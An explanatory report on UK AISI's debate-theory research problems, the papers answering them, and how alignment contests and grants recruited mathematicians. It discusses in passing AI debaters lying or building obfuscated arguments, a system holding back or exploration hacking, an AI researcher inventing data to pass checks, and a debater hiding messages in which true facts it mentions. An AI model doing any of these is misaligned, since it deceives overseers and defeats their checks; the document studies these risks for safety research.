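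Bob can avoid this by using conditional probabilities. The first block has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the flaw is in one of the other nine, so the second has an 8/9 chance. If the first nine are true, the tenth must be false. The computer then never draws ten true blocks, which matches Bob's 0% estimate, although each block on its own still has a 90% chance. Bob does the same in the later rounds, and by the end he rates single steps at 99.9%.

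The judge now checks the step that Alice chose. If she says that Bob's 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. The step is true 999 times in 1,000, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 99.9% is too high also gains her nothing on average. Her only other reward comes from matching Bob's first estimate. In this case an honest "no" always matches it and a false answer never does, so she is better off telling the truth.

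### What the theorem guarantees

One part of the theorem covers an honest Alice, and another covers a dishonest one. If Alice answers correctly, can also answer every subclaim correctly, and makes an argument that meets a stability condition, she earns at least a fixed amount on average, whatever Bob does. If Bob gives a false probability, he either sticks to it until the judge contradicts him or switches to honest numbers and becomes inconsistent. The stakes rise so that catching him makes up for earlier losses. For example, if the stakes were 1, 3, 9 and 27, Alice could lose the first three rounds completely and still come out ahead by winning the fourth.

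The other part applies to any strategy Alice might use, even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. For each strategy, some Bob with a limited amount of computing beyond hers can hold her average reward to little more than the honest amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If the honest amount is 1 and she is right 80% of the time, she earns at most about 0.8. This is the part that matters for safety, because false answers lower the most she can earn.

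Together, the two parts describe what happens if Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can. In any approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice gives the right answer with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is an error tolerance. If ε is 0.01, she is right more than 95% of the time. An earlier version gave 1 − 4ε, but three new co-authors found and fixed an error in its main theorem.

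Developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's average reward, which falls below a known level if her arguments are not good enough. The theorem concerns average rewards, so it does not guarantee the verdict in any single debate, and it assumes that training reaches the equilibrium. It directly supports only the second of the sketch's four claims.

### What stability requires

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cause only a small error in the probability of its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ.

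Suppose Alice's argument has ten true steps and needs all of them. A dishonest Bob gives each step a 98% chance of being true instead of 100%. If at most one step can be false at a time, the conclusion's probability falls by 20 percentage points, so ρ is 10. Suppose instead that she has eleven true pieces of evidence and needs only a majority of them. At least six would have to be false together to change the conclusion, so the same 2% doubt about each piece lowers the conclusion's probability by less than four points, and ρ is below 2.

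In the argument that needs every step, Bob can be badly wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each part, so Alice gains little by catching any one of his errors. Raising the stakes faster would make up for this, but the reward for a correct first answer would then be tiny compared with the rewards in later rounds, and training would need many more debates to learn from it. Letting Bob win without finding the flaw therefore means that some sound but delicate arguments lose as well.

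In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' view, an argument that depends on very small changes in one subclaim is unreliable anyway. In the software example, Alice could supply many tests. Bob might doubt each one, but together they would make it likely that the program works.

When an argument uses many pieces of evidence, they have to be independent. Eleven studies that use the same faulty dataset should count as one. Stability affects only whether an honest Alice can win, so a lack of stability makes debate less useful but not unsafe. However, if developers use majority voting to make an argument stable, a mistake about independence could lead them to accept a false conclusion. The protocol does not check for independence, so someone has to establish it in another way.

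### How the theorem's weak points became questions

In August 2025 UK AISI published a longer list for The Alignment Project. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* page has ten subproblems about debate, many of them about parts of this theorem.

One problem is the size of the estimator. In the proof, Bob keeps a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, twenty have more than a million, and 1,000 have a number with 302 digits. That is why the example above used three rounds of ten instead of one round of 1,000. Bob's size also depends on the number of rounds and on how much advantage Alice is allowed, and halving that limit makes him about four times larger. UK AISI asks for a proof that either removes one of these factors or shows that it can't be removed.

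Another question is how to find Bob. The proof starts with an estimator that treats all the combinations as equally likely, and repeatedly corrects whichever error Alice could exploit. The finished estimator is small enough to run, but the procedure that produces it is not practical, because each correction requires true answers that take exponential time to compute. Developers would instead train Bob in the usual way, and the theorem does not guarantee that this would produce an estimator as good. UK AISI suspects that exponential time is necessary in general, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also asks for reasonable assumptions under which a faster method would work.

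The theorem also relies on a strong assumption, that an honest Alice knows where Bob is most wrong. Suppose he rates two true subclaims at 97% and 80%. If she mistakenly thinks that 80% is about right for the second, she will pursue the first and miss his larger error. UK AISI asks whether she could manage with less accurate estimates. The May agenda already included this question, but outsiders could do little with it until the paper containing the proof it referred to came out in June.

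The hardest of these questions to state precisely is about systematic human error. A judge who is wrong about 1% of questions would be right 99% of the time if questions came up at random, but Alice chooses where the debate goes and might lead every debate into that 1%. UK AISI asks whether Bob could block questions that exploit such biases, even if nobody knows in advance which questions do so.

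One reader of the May agenda doubted that this could work, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of people. Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored the sketch and helped introduce AI debate in 2018, replied that the theory could start by assuming that people are wrong on some unknown small fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether changing which questions fall in that fraction could reverse the conclusion and, if so, report that it was uncertain. For example, a conclusion that depends on one human answer would fail this check, while one supported by 900 out of 1,000 answers would survive ten errors. This approach gives theorists something definite to work with, though Irving acknowledged that it still requires a big assumption about people.

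Some of the other subproblems ask for changes to the protocol:

- Prover-estimator debate dropped the counterarguments of the original version. UK AISI asks for a protocol that brings them back, and ideally lets debaters cross-examine each other, which could catch a debater who uses one word in two senses.
- Most real arguments have at least one unstable point. If Alice misunderstands the question at the start, everything after that is wasted. The theorem deals with this by assuming that everyone knows where such points are, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes to do less damage than deliberate ones, and wants someone to make that idea precise.
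- Another subproblem asks for debate rules that prevent exploration hacking. One suggestion is to let debaters improve on an answer that is correct but not the best possible.

### The Alignment Project's wider list

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has separate pages for different disciplines, including complexity theory, information theory, learning theory and reinforcement learning. The Alignment Project suggests that readers go straight to their own field instead of reading from beginning to end. The pages run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. They also cover AI control, which aims to prevent harm from systems that may be misaligned.

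Each topic on the complexity page has a summary of the problem, a reason it matters and, in nearly every case, some example subproblems. For example, the topic on independent evidence is about the possibility that an AI system might offer many pieces of evidence that look separate but come from one source. The stated reason it matters is that people could then become overconfident, especially because human judges tend to have similar biases. The subproblems include finding practical ways to tell whether evidence is independent and working out how much independence the debate theorem needs. A list of suggested reading follows.

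| Topic on the complexity page | Subproblems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debate protocols | 10 | Shrink the estimator or show that this is impossible |
| Independence of evidence | 5 | Find a weaker kind of independence that still makes arguments stable |
| Backdoors | 5 | Find a natural class of functions that is easier to defend than to learn |
| Prover-verifier games | 4 | Find problems for which a weak checker provably cannot guarantee safety |
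| Small circuits on top of heuristic functions | 3 | Identify safety tools that combine a simple program with parts nobody fully understands |
| Unexploitable search | 3 | Show that a system makes no use of the freedom a task leaves |
| Correctness and honesty | 2 | Define honesty so that debate needs less stability or computing |
| Heuristic arguments | 2 | Prove the computational no-coincidence conjecture |
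| New paradigms for alignment | 0 | None |

The topic on honesty concerns questions with no certain answer. The theorem gives no guarantee about the model's answers to these, because it covers only questions that debate can answer correctly. UK AISI would like a guarantee that the model at least gives its real best guess. It suggests a possible definition, roughly that no small program using the model's own abilities could distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than by chance. If such a program existed, the model could in some sense have detected that certain answers were wrong.

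The questions about backdoors and heuristic arguments include two conjectures from ARC. UK AISI asks researchers to prove the no-coincidence conjecture, although ARC doubts that anyone can. UK AISI also asks for ways to estimate the probability of rare failures, and would welcome a "galactic algorithm", one that beats the alternatives only on inputs far too large to occur in practice. MIRI's 2014 agenda was also open to solutions that nobody could run, but UK AISI has a safety case sketch where it can look for uses for them.

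The Alignment Project acknowledges that its level of detail is uneven and asks readers not to treat detail as a sign of importance. Many of the questions are about debate and other forms of scalable oversight because UK AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on those areas. The project planned to bring the other areas up to a similar level of detail in later versions. Even so, specialists are likely to choose questions they can start on, and ten specific subproblems with a published proof behind them are easier to start on than a topic that has none.

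It is not clear who will write the later versions. Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research. In August 2026, UK AISI wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that the fund was closed to applications and unlikely to have a successor that year, but that the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### Other government programmes

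Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which began with a design for a safe system instead of a list of questions. In this design, an AI system would have to submit each plan with a proof that the plan meets a formal specification within a mathematical model of the world, and a separate program would check the proof. For example, a system that helps to run an electricity grid might have to prove that its plan keeps the risk of a blackout below a set level.

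ARIA's approach is closer to full formal verification than UK AISI's asymptotic guarantees are. The value of a proof about a model of the grid depends on how accurate the model is. The debate theorem needs no mathematical model of the world, but it relies on human judges and on training that reaches the equilibrium. ARIA's approach suits a programme that pays teams to build parts of one system. UK AISI's is easier for outsiders to join, because someone who shrinks the estimator has made progress on a listed problem even if nobody builds the system in the sketch.

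No other government appears to have published a comparable list of theory problems. The Canadian AI Safety Institute supports the UK AI Security Institute by backing the Alignment Project.

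## What has been proved on the UK problems, and does it strengthen the safety argument?

By the end of 2026, theorists had at least partly answered several of the UK questions about debate. Most of these results support the second of the sketch's four claims, that the debate game rewards correct answers. There was much less progress on whether real systems would learn to play the game well, and a developer still could not use the sketch to show that a particular system is safe.

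### Ten months of grants

The Alignment Project announced its first grants on 20 February 2026, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI. A second round was due to open, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the fund had closed to applications by August.

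At least two papers published in 2026 thank the project for funding. One, from July, is about proofs that an AI system can give to a weaker checker. The other, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), is experimental. Few of the other projects appear to have published results yet, but this is weak evidence about whether they will succeed, because ten months is a short time for theoretical work, which often takes a year or more to go from a question to a paper.

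The field also started with few papers. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of alignment research, listed only four on asymptotic guarantees in early 2026.

### A simpler opponent

In its list, UK AISI asked for a way to make the estimator in prover-estimator debate, called Bob, smaller. In the corrected proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob's size includes a factor of over a billion even when each round has only ten subclaims. UK AISI also asked whether stability was the right condition.

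The original definition of stability was wrong. It limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities, such as the chance that step ten is true if the first nine are. The corrected definition limits his errors in each step's overall probability. The correction is dated July 2026, almost a year after UK AISI published a list that built on the theorem.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the three theorists who found the mistake, then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind on a different protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too delicately on those answers, in which case she loses, or picks one subclaim at random for the next round. At the end, a human judge answers the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

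Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some conclusion, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false answer.

If she says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single false answer could reverse the majority, and Bob would find it one time in 50. The protocol lets him object to an argument that depends this heavily on one answer.

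Li and colleagues measure delicacy with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and the sensitivity is the smallest total weight that allows this. For 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9. For 50 out of 99, the total is 50.

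Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, so he finds one with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

The chance of catching a dishonest Alice shrinks with every round. If the limit on sensitivity is 4 and there are three rounds, she loses at least one debate in 64 (4³) on average. Developers could catch her with 99% probability by running about 293 debates on the same question, with one human judgement in each. With 99 subclaims per round, checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

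This improves on the earlier theorem because the guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one holds on average over many questions. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he may have to change his whenever she changes hers. Li and colleagues expect the new game to be easier to train on, though their paper contains no experiments.

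They also proved that if a method can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, the number of questions it needs grows at least as fast as the sensitivity raised to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, a sensitivity of 4 in each and no repeated questions, any such method needs at least 52 judgements to be right 90% of the time. So UK AISI's question about stability has a fairly complete answer for methods of this kind. Theorists would have to assume more about human judgement to do better.

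Under this protocol, as in prover-estimator debate, Alice still loses with some sound arguments, such as one that depends on 1,000 steps all being true. In the three-round example, a dishonest Alice may also win 63 out of 64 debates, so the reward would do little to discourage lying unless developers ran many debates on each question.

It is not clear that the UK list prompted this work. The paper cites neither the list nor the safety case sketch, and its acknowledgements credit other funders.

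### Checking without a second debater

Debate works only if two systems have similar abilities and at least one has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked whether a single untrusted system could prove its answers to a weaker checker, which bears on the list's question about which problems allow guarantees in prover-verifier games. This is the July paper that the Alignment Project helped to fund. All three researchers work at MIT, where Yael Kalai is a cryptographer.

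Cryptographers have long known how to check a powerful computer's work using little computation, but their best-known methods require an exact description of every step. Nobody has such a description of human judgement. UK AISI's researchers therefore insist that useful results must "relativize", meaning they still hold when part of the computation is a black box that can be queried but not inspected.

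Chen and colleagues achieve this for computations that are robust, meaning that the conclusion stays the same even if a small share of the black box's answers are wrong. Suppose an AI system reviews a long contract, which involves 10,000 questions that a person could answer, and the verdict would survive errors in 5% of them. One of their methods works like this:

1. The system does the whole review and records each question with its answer.
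2. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change an entry later.
3. It proves, with an established cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to its verdict.
4. The checker picks 40 entries at random, and people answer those questions themselves.

If at most 5% of the entries are wrong, the verdict is still right. If more are wrong, 40 random checks will miss all of them at most about 13% of the time. Overall, the theorem guarantees only that a false verdict passes at most half the time, so ten separate runs would reduce that chance to at most about one in 1,000.

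Robustness is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues note that a computation that tolerates errors in 5% of its answers has a sensitivity of at most about 20. The restriction to robust computations is hard to avoid, because other researchers had already proved that no single-system method of this type works for every computation. If the verdict depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

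Chen and colleagues' second method needs only one query to the black box, but the black box must be a polynomial of fairly low degree, a kind of formula that a cheater cannot alter in only a few places. The query is usually a random point that corresponds to no real question. A human judge could not answer it, although someone could prepare a database that does.

A larger obstacle for the safety case is that the checker needs a precise description of the computation in advance. People might be able to write one for the contract review by specifying which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. But the sketch's AI researcher does open-ended work, and nobody has a program that defines a good research paper. Chen and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with finding out which realistic tasks are robust.

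### How much the judge has to read

UK AISI's own researchers worked with theorists from Google DeepMind, Haifa and Rutgers to study how much human time debate requires. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes 20 bits because there are about 2²⁰ gates, then reads the values of that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. More generally, if a debate of reasonable length with an efficient judge can settle a problem, some debate can settle it with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

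The result suggests that human time need not be the main obstacle to debate. However, it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error. An obfuscated argument works because a real Bob, with limited computing power, can't find it. The theorem therefore shows how short the judge's part could be, but not whether a debate between real debaters would reach the right gate.

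### Learning from a judge

The results so far describe the best way to play. The sketch's first claim is that training produces systems that play this way. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists have largely ignored this claim.

In their model, debaters meet questions one at a time. They know only a set of standards the judge might hold, and they learn from each verdict. This is harder than ordinary learning from labelled examples because nobody tells them the right answer. If Alice says "yes" and loses, "yes" may be wrong, or she may have defended a right answer badly.

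Lechner and colleagues found cases in which debaters who try to beat each other can never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose the arguments that reveal most about the judge's standards. This is awkward for the safety case because debate sets systems against each other so that developers need not trust either one, and developers would have to trust a cooperating pair to aim for the right answer.

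The paper's other main result is about judges who make mistakes. In some cases, debaters who would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge make a number proportional to d × k when the judge gives k wrong verdicts. Suppose d is 20 and the judge is wrong in 50 of 5,000 debates. Ignoring constant factors, the debaters make about 1,000 mistakes, a rate of 20%, although the judge was wrong only 1% of the time. In ordinary online learning with a comparable problem, there would be about 100 mistakes.

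Theorists constructed these cases to be difficult, so real training may go much better. But UK AISI had asked for protocols that survive systematic human error, and this result suggests that both the rules and the learning process must tolerate a few bad verdicts.

### Tests with real debaters

There appears to be no published test of whether obfuscated arguments arise when today's language models debate. The evidence that they arise comes mainly from experiments Beth Barnes described in 2020, in which people played the debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that training could lead models to such arguments in some settings. That is plausible, since these arguments can win debates, but nobody has shown how often a model would discover them.

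In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, another page of the list, UK AISI asks researchers to test stability by making small changes to debates and seeing whether the outcome changes. It said it knew of no earlier work on this question. A researcher could, for example, reword a few of the questions that a judge answers and count how often the final verdict flips. No such study of the new protocols seems to have appeared either.

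The same page includes a request for someone to run a probabilistic protocol, such as prover-estimator debate, with existing language models. Earlier experiments used something closer to the original debate game, so they cannot settle whether the new rules work. Researchers had also found it hard to show any benefit from exchanges longer than two turns, even with the most capable models.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports using debate to train a system that is more capable than its judge, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that biases in judgement undermine the method. Both could be right, because a judge may benefit from debate on average and still have biases that a capable debater could learn to exploit.

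The closest thing to debate in large-scale use may be in mathematics. Li and colleagues point to DeepSeek's training of a system in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Mathematics is a favourable setting for debate because a proof is usually either correct or incorrect.

### Why the safety case has moved so little

| Claim in the sketch | What the new work adds | What the claim still lacks |
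|---|---|---|
| The systems learned to play well | A simpler strategy for Bob; a first theory of learning from verdicts, with discouraging examples | Evidence that a trained system is not holding back |
| The game rewards correctness | Guarantees for each question; a limit on what such methods can do; checks that need only one system | Reliable judges, and tests with real models |
| Behaviour holds in deployment | No new theorem | A guarantee that covers a system in use |
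| Mostly right is enough | A warning that honest debaters can still do harm | A way to stop a system exploiting its free choices |

The warning in the last row comes from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). A debater can be honest and keep to the task, yet still use the transcript to disclose information its developers did not want disclosed. For example, it might encode a message in its choice of which true facts to mention. A theorem about correct answers would not rule this out.

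The difficulty with the first two claims is that a theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions. A theorist can fully answer a subproblem by weakening an assumption or strengthening the conclusion, but a developer also has to show that the assumptions hold for a particular system. Some assumptions are much easier to check than others.

Li and colleagues' protocol makes one part of the safety argument easier, because an ordinary program could in principle do Bob's job of calculating weights and drawing a subclaim at random. Developers would then not have to worry that a trained Bob was holding back. The calculation may be slow when there are many subclaims, because the number of possible sensitive blocks doubles with each added subclaim, but a simple rule such as a majority vote avoids this.

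Other assumptions are harder to check. The theorem treats the judge's answers as the truth, so any consistent bias in the judge becomes part of the "correct" answer. It also assumes that correct answers to the subclaims settle the original claim. Suppose the AI researcher in the sketch has invented the data for an experiment. Alice claims that the data are genuine and offers 99 subclaims, each saying that some column has the expected average or range. All 99 could be true because she invented the data to fit them, and Bob would then find no false answer however many debates he ran.

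Under the protocol, Alice should lose as soon as she proposes a decomposition like this. That requires somebody to notice that invented data can pass all 99 tests, and people need help with this kind of judgement when a system is more capable than they are.

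## How many outside mathematicians did each list draw, and did they stay?

ARC received 197 proposals for its prize and UK AISI received more than 800 applications for its grants, but neither total separates outside mathematicians from people who already worked on alignment. MIRI never asked anyone to enter or apply. Most of the evidence about who came and who stayed therefore comes from individual careers. These suggest that theorists usually came through colleagues, local groups and jobs, and that a published problem was only part of the reason.

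### Responses to each list

A fair comparison would start with everyone who responded to each list, exclude those who already worked on alignment, and check how many of the rest were still working on it two years later. Only part of this information is available.

| | MIRI's agenda | ELK prize | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | No entry process | 197 proposals | Over 800 applications |
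| Successful | Not applicable | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | 60 projects |
| Money awarded | None | $274,000 | About £27 million |
| Outside mathematicians | A few likely cases | At least one prizewinner | No figure announced |
| Still in alignment two years on | At least one | At least two prizewinners, one of them an outsider | Too early to tell before 2028 |

The number of responses partly reflects the money on offer. The UK fund comes to about £34,000 per application, and ARC's awards come to about $1,400 per proposal. The fund therefore paid out roughly thirty times as much per response and drew about four times as many responses.

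An ELK proposal was an attempt to solve the problem, so each entrant first had to learn the rules ARC had set, whereas a grant application is a plan for future work that an established researcher can sometimes adapt from work already under way. The 800 applications may therefore have involved less new thinking about alignment per person than the 197 proposals, though each successful applicant will go on to do far more.

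### MIRI's mathematicians

MIRI's agenda was a paper on a website, and readers could work on its problems without telling anyone. MIRI also recruited by holding workshops and paying the expenses of local discussion groups called MIRIx.

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*, was finishing a mathematics doctorate at UCLA around the time the agenda appeared. He worked on logical uncertainty with a MIRIx group in Los Angeles, then joined MIRI. He was still publishing on the theory of agents in 2021, so he easily passes the two-year test. It is harder to say what drew him in, because the group also gave him people to discuss the agenda's problems with.

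Andrew Critch, another co-author of the paper, also trained as a mathematician. He was still working on AI safety in 2026, but he doesn't count as an outsider here because he knew MIRI's circle well before the agenda came out.

In 2013, a year before the agenda, Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote a paper for MIRI on the limits of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. Sawin then made his career in number theory, so a count of people who stayed would leave him out, although he had contributed a theorem on the kind of question MIRI wanted answered. Short visits like his can serve an organisation that mainly wants results, but building a field takes more people like Garrabrant.

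These three are easy to find because they wrote papers. Someone who attended one workshop, found the problems unpromising and left would not have left papers, so the known careers make MIRI's recruitment look more successful than it was. Staying also depended on MIRI having a job to offer, and in 2024 it parted with the team that had continued this work.

### The ELK prizewinners

In the contest's first round, 25 people sent the Alignment Research Center 30 proposals. At the same ratio of people to proposals, the whole contest would have drawn about 160 people.

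Sam Marks, who won the largest award in that round, was then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard. By 2025 he was working on ways to extract secret knowledge from language models, which is close to the contest's subject. He is the clearest case of an outside mathematician who answered one of the three lists, won an award and stayed in the field.

Jacob Hilton, another winner from that round, also stayed, and by 2026 he was publishing research for ARC. He has a doctorate in mathematics, but he was already in the field before the contest, having worked at OpenAI, where he helped write a test of whether language models give truthful answers. The contest may still have led him to ARC. Abram Demski, who won a prize later in the contest, was already a researcher at MIRI.

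The contest therefore found at least one newcomer and gave people already in or near the field a way to show ARC how they thought. Winners are the entrants most likely to continue, since ARC had just paid them and told them their ideas were good. What the other entrants did afterwards would be a better test of whether the contest enlarged the field, and ARC could find out fairly easily by writing to them.

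One example shows how a contest can draw someone further in. Before the first round closed, David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, had won a retroactive prize for an idea he thought he would have been only half as likely to have without reading a comment by Scott Viteri. He divided the prize using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if he joins first and raises the chance of the idea from one half to one if he joins second, for an average of a quarter. Dalrymple therefore suggested giving Viteri 25% of the money, and believed that ARC did so. Viteri then won $10,000 for a proposal of his own. Dalrymple later designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

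### What an entry cost in time

Holden Karnofsky, who was ineligible to win because he sat on ARC's board, spent about 10 to 15 hours before he had anything he thought was good enough for a prize. He spent several of those hours on the report and several more thinking about counterexamples. His proposals took another 10 to 15 hours. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had discussed AI at length with Christiano, the head of ARC.

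His proposals would have earned $15,000, or $500 to $750 an hour, but few entrants could expect that. If every proposal had taken 25 hours, ARC's $274,000 would have come to about $56 an hour, and most proposals earned nothing. That gives a tenured mathematician little financial reason to enter. A student has more reason to, because the contest takes only a few evenings and could lead to a job.

Entrants could also gain without winning. Karnofsky said that he understood the problem well enough to see why it was hard, which was what he had wanted. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one entrant who won nothing wrote that they had spent much of their time on what seemed to be dead ends but had learned some basics of machine learning. They were unsure whether their failure reflected their fitness for the field. That uncertainty is a drawback of recruiting by contest,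 since someone who would have done well with a year's guidance may decide after six weeks of failure to do something else.

### From 800 applications to 60 projects

The Alignment Project gave applicants more money and more help. It opened on 30 July 2025 and closed to first-stage applications on 10 September, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Applicants were due to hear a week later. The call invited experts and people "just beginning to explore" the research areas, and UK AISI said it needed researchers from fields that might never have considered the topic.

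UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60 of the 101 for grants. The UK government says the funded projects came from eight countries.

UK AISI did not say in its announcement how many of the grantees were new to alignment. The three projects that it described show why the number would be hard to settle:

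- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio was already a prominent voice on AI safety.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape people's choices. With colleagues, they plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users over time, and what happens if developers make it deliberately forget things.
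- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that should settle on its solutions according to a known probability distribution. With today's methods it is hard to predict which solution training will reach.

Bergemann and Morris look like the newcomers the fund hoped for, but they are economists, so a strict count of outside mathematicians would leave them out. Silverstein is a physicist, and Ganguli had studied neural networks for years, though mostly for reasons other than alignment. The fund deliberately covered many disciplines, so counting only mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists would understate how many new people it reached.

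Yael Kalai, the cryptographer who worked with Chen and Xi on checking an untrusted system, is a closer fit. But a grant can also pay for work that a researcher would have done anyway and now describes as alignment. Finding out whether a grant changed what a researcher worked on would require comparing grantees with similar applicants who narrowly missed out. UK AISI could make this comparison using the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down.

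Grants offered newcomers some things that a prize could not. Besides money and computing, UK AISI offered grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. This could matter most to people from other fields, who may know the mathematics well but not which assumptions about AI systems are reasonable. The fund also had well-known advisers. On UK AISI's website, the theoretical computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln endorsed the fund's aim of provable guarantees. Lincoln argued that such guarantees suit problems where a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure". Goldwasser's support might well influence academics deciding whether the topic is respectable, because she has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

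### Who paid, and the missing second round

According to UK AISI, the fund's backers added £12 million between its launch and February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of that amount and about a fifth of the fund's total. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic funders also joined.

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still had a note that applications should reopen in the summer, but the second round had not opened by August.

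This left more than 700 unsuccessful applications without an obvious second chance. Some applicants may never have intended to work on alignment without a large grant, but others had spent weeks applying their expertise to the list. An outside mathematician's first attempt is partly practice, so a single round favours people who already know how to write about alignment.

The two-year test cannot be applied to the grantees before February 2028. Some may still be spending their grants then, and continuing to work on alignment after the money runs out will be a better sign that they have moved into the field.

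### When the authors of a list leave

An outsider working on a listed problem needs someone to explain what the answer is for and to notice when it arrives. The people who do this have changed jobs nearly as often as the people they recruited. Christiano ran ARC's prize, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now leads ARC again (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

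In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving and two others from UK AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, launched a non-profit with four researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that studies the mathematics of how networks learn. They named it Sequent in their launch post, *Sequent*, and later renamed it Resolution. It aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. More researchers from the UK team planned to join.

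Irving and Pfau had co-written the debate safety case sketch, and their new organisation, Resolution, plans to work on much the same topics, including debate, learning theory and heuristic arguments. Its founders still expect research in one area to produce problems for specialists in another. For example, they think complexity theorists could resolve some of the conjectures from research on heuristic arguments. But they want these people in one building, talking regularly, because they think superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

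That is an argument against relying on a published list to direct research. A problem posted online may take months to reach the right theorist, who then takes a year to publish an answer. In person, a colleague can point out the next day that the problem rests on a wrong assumption. But a published problem can reach someone its authors would never have thought to hire.

Resolution does not currently plan to recruit early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers and may worsen the shortage of experienced people who can lead new teams. They say they are talking to other organisations that focus on training newcomers. For now, a student who makes a promising start on a problem from the UK list would have to look for a job elsewhere, though a professor who solves one might find a job at Resolution.

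There are few other permanent posts for theorists. ARC has only eight employees, and Irving told 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and a podcast about AI, that the leading AI companies have not built large theory teams, although they now say they want to do more theory. Sixty grants can support more theorists than these organisations have permanent posts for, so many grantees who want to continue will have to work in a university department that accepts alignment as mathematics or computer science.

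### Recruiting through meetings

UK AISI also sought researchers through a conference. A week after the fund opened, Irving posted an invitation on an online forum for users of Lean, the proof-checking language. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025) described an invitation-only meeting in London from 29 to 31 October, with some help towards travel costs. Irving wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so.

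Irving suggested that Lean users could help by checking the software that safety measures run on or by formalising the mathematical results. When one reader asked why complexity theory was relevant, he answered with links to the published list and its complexity page, which let him give a stranger a detailed answer in one line. He made the first contact not through the list but by going to a place where the people he wanted already talked to each other.

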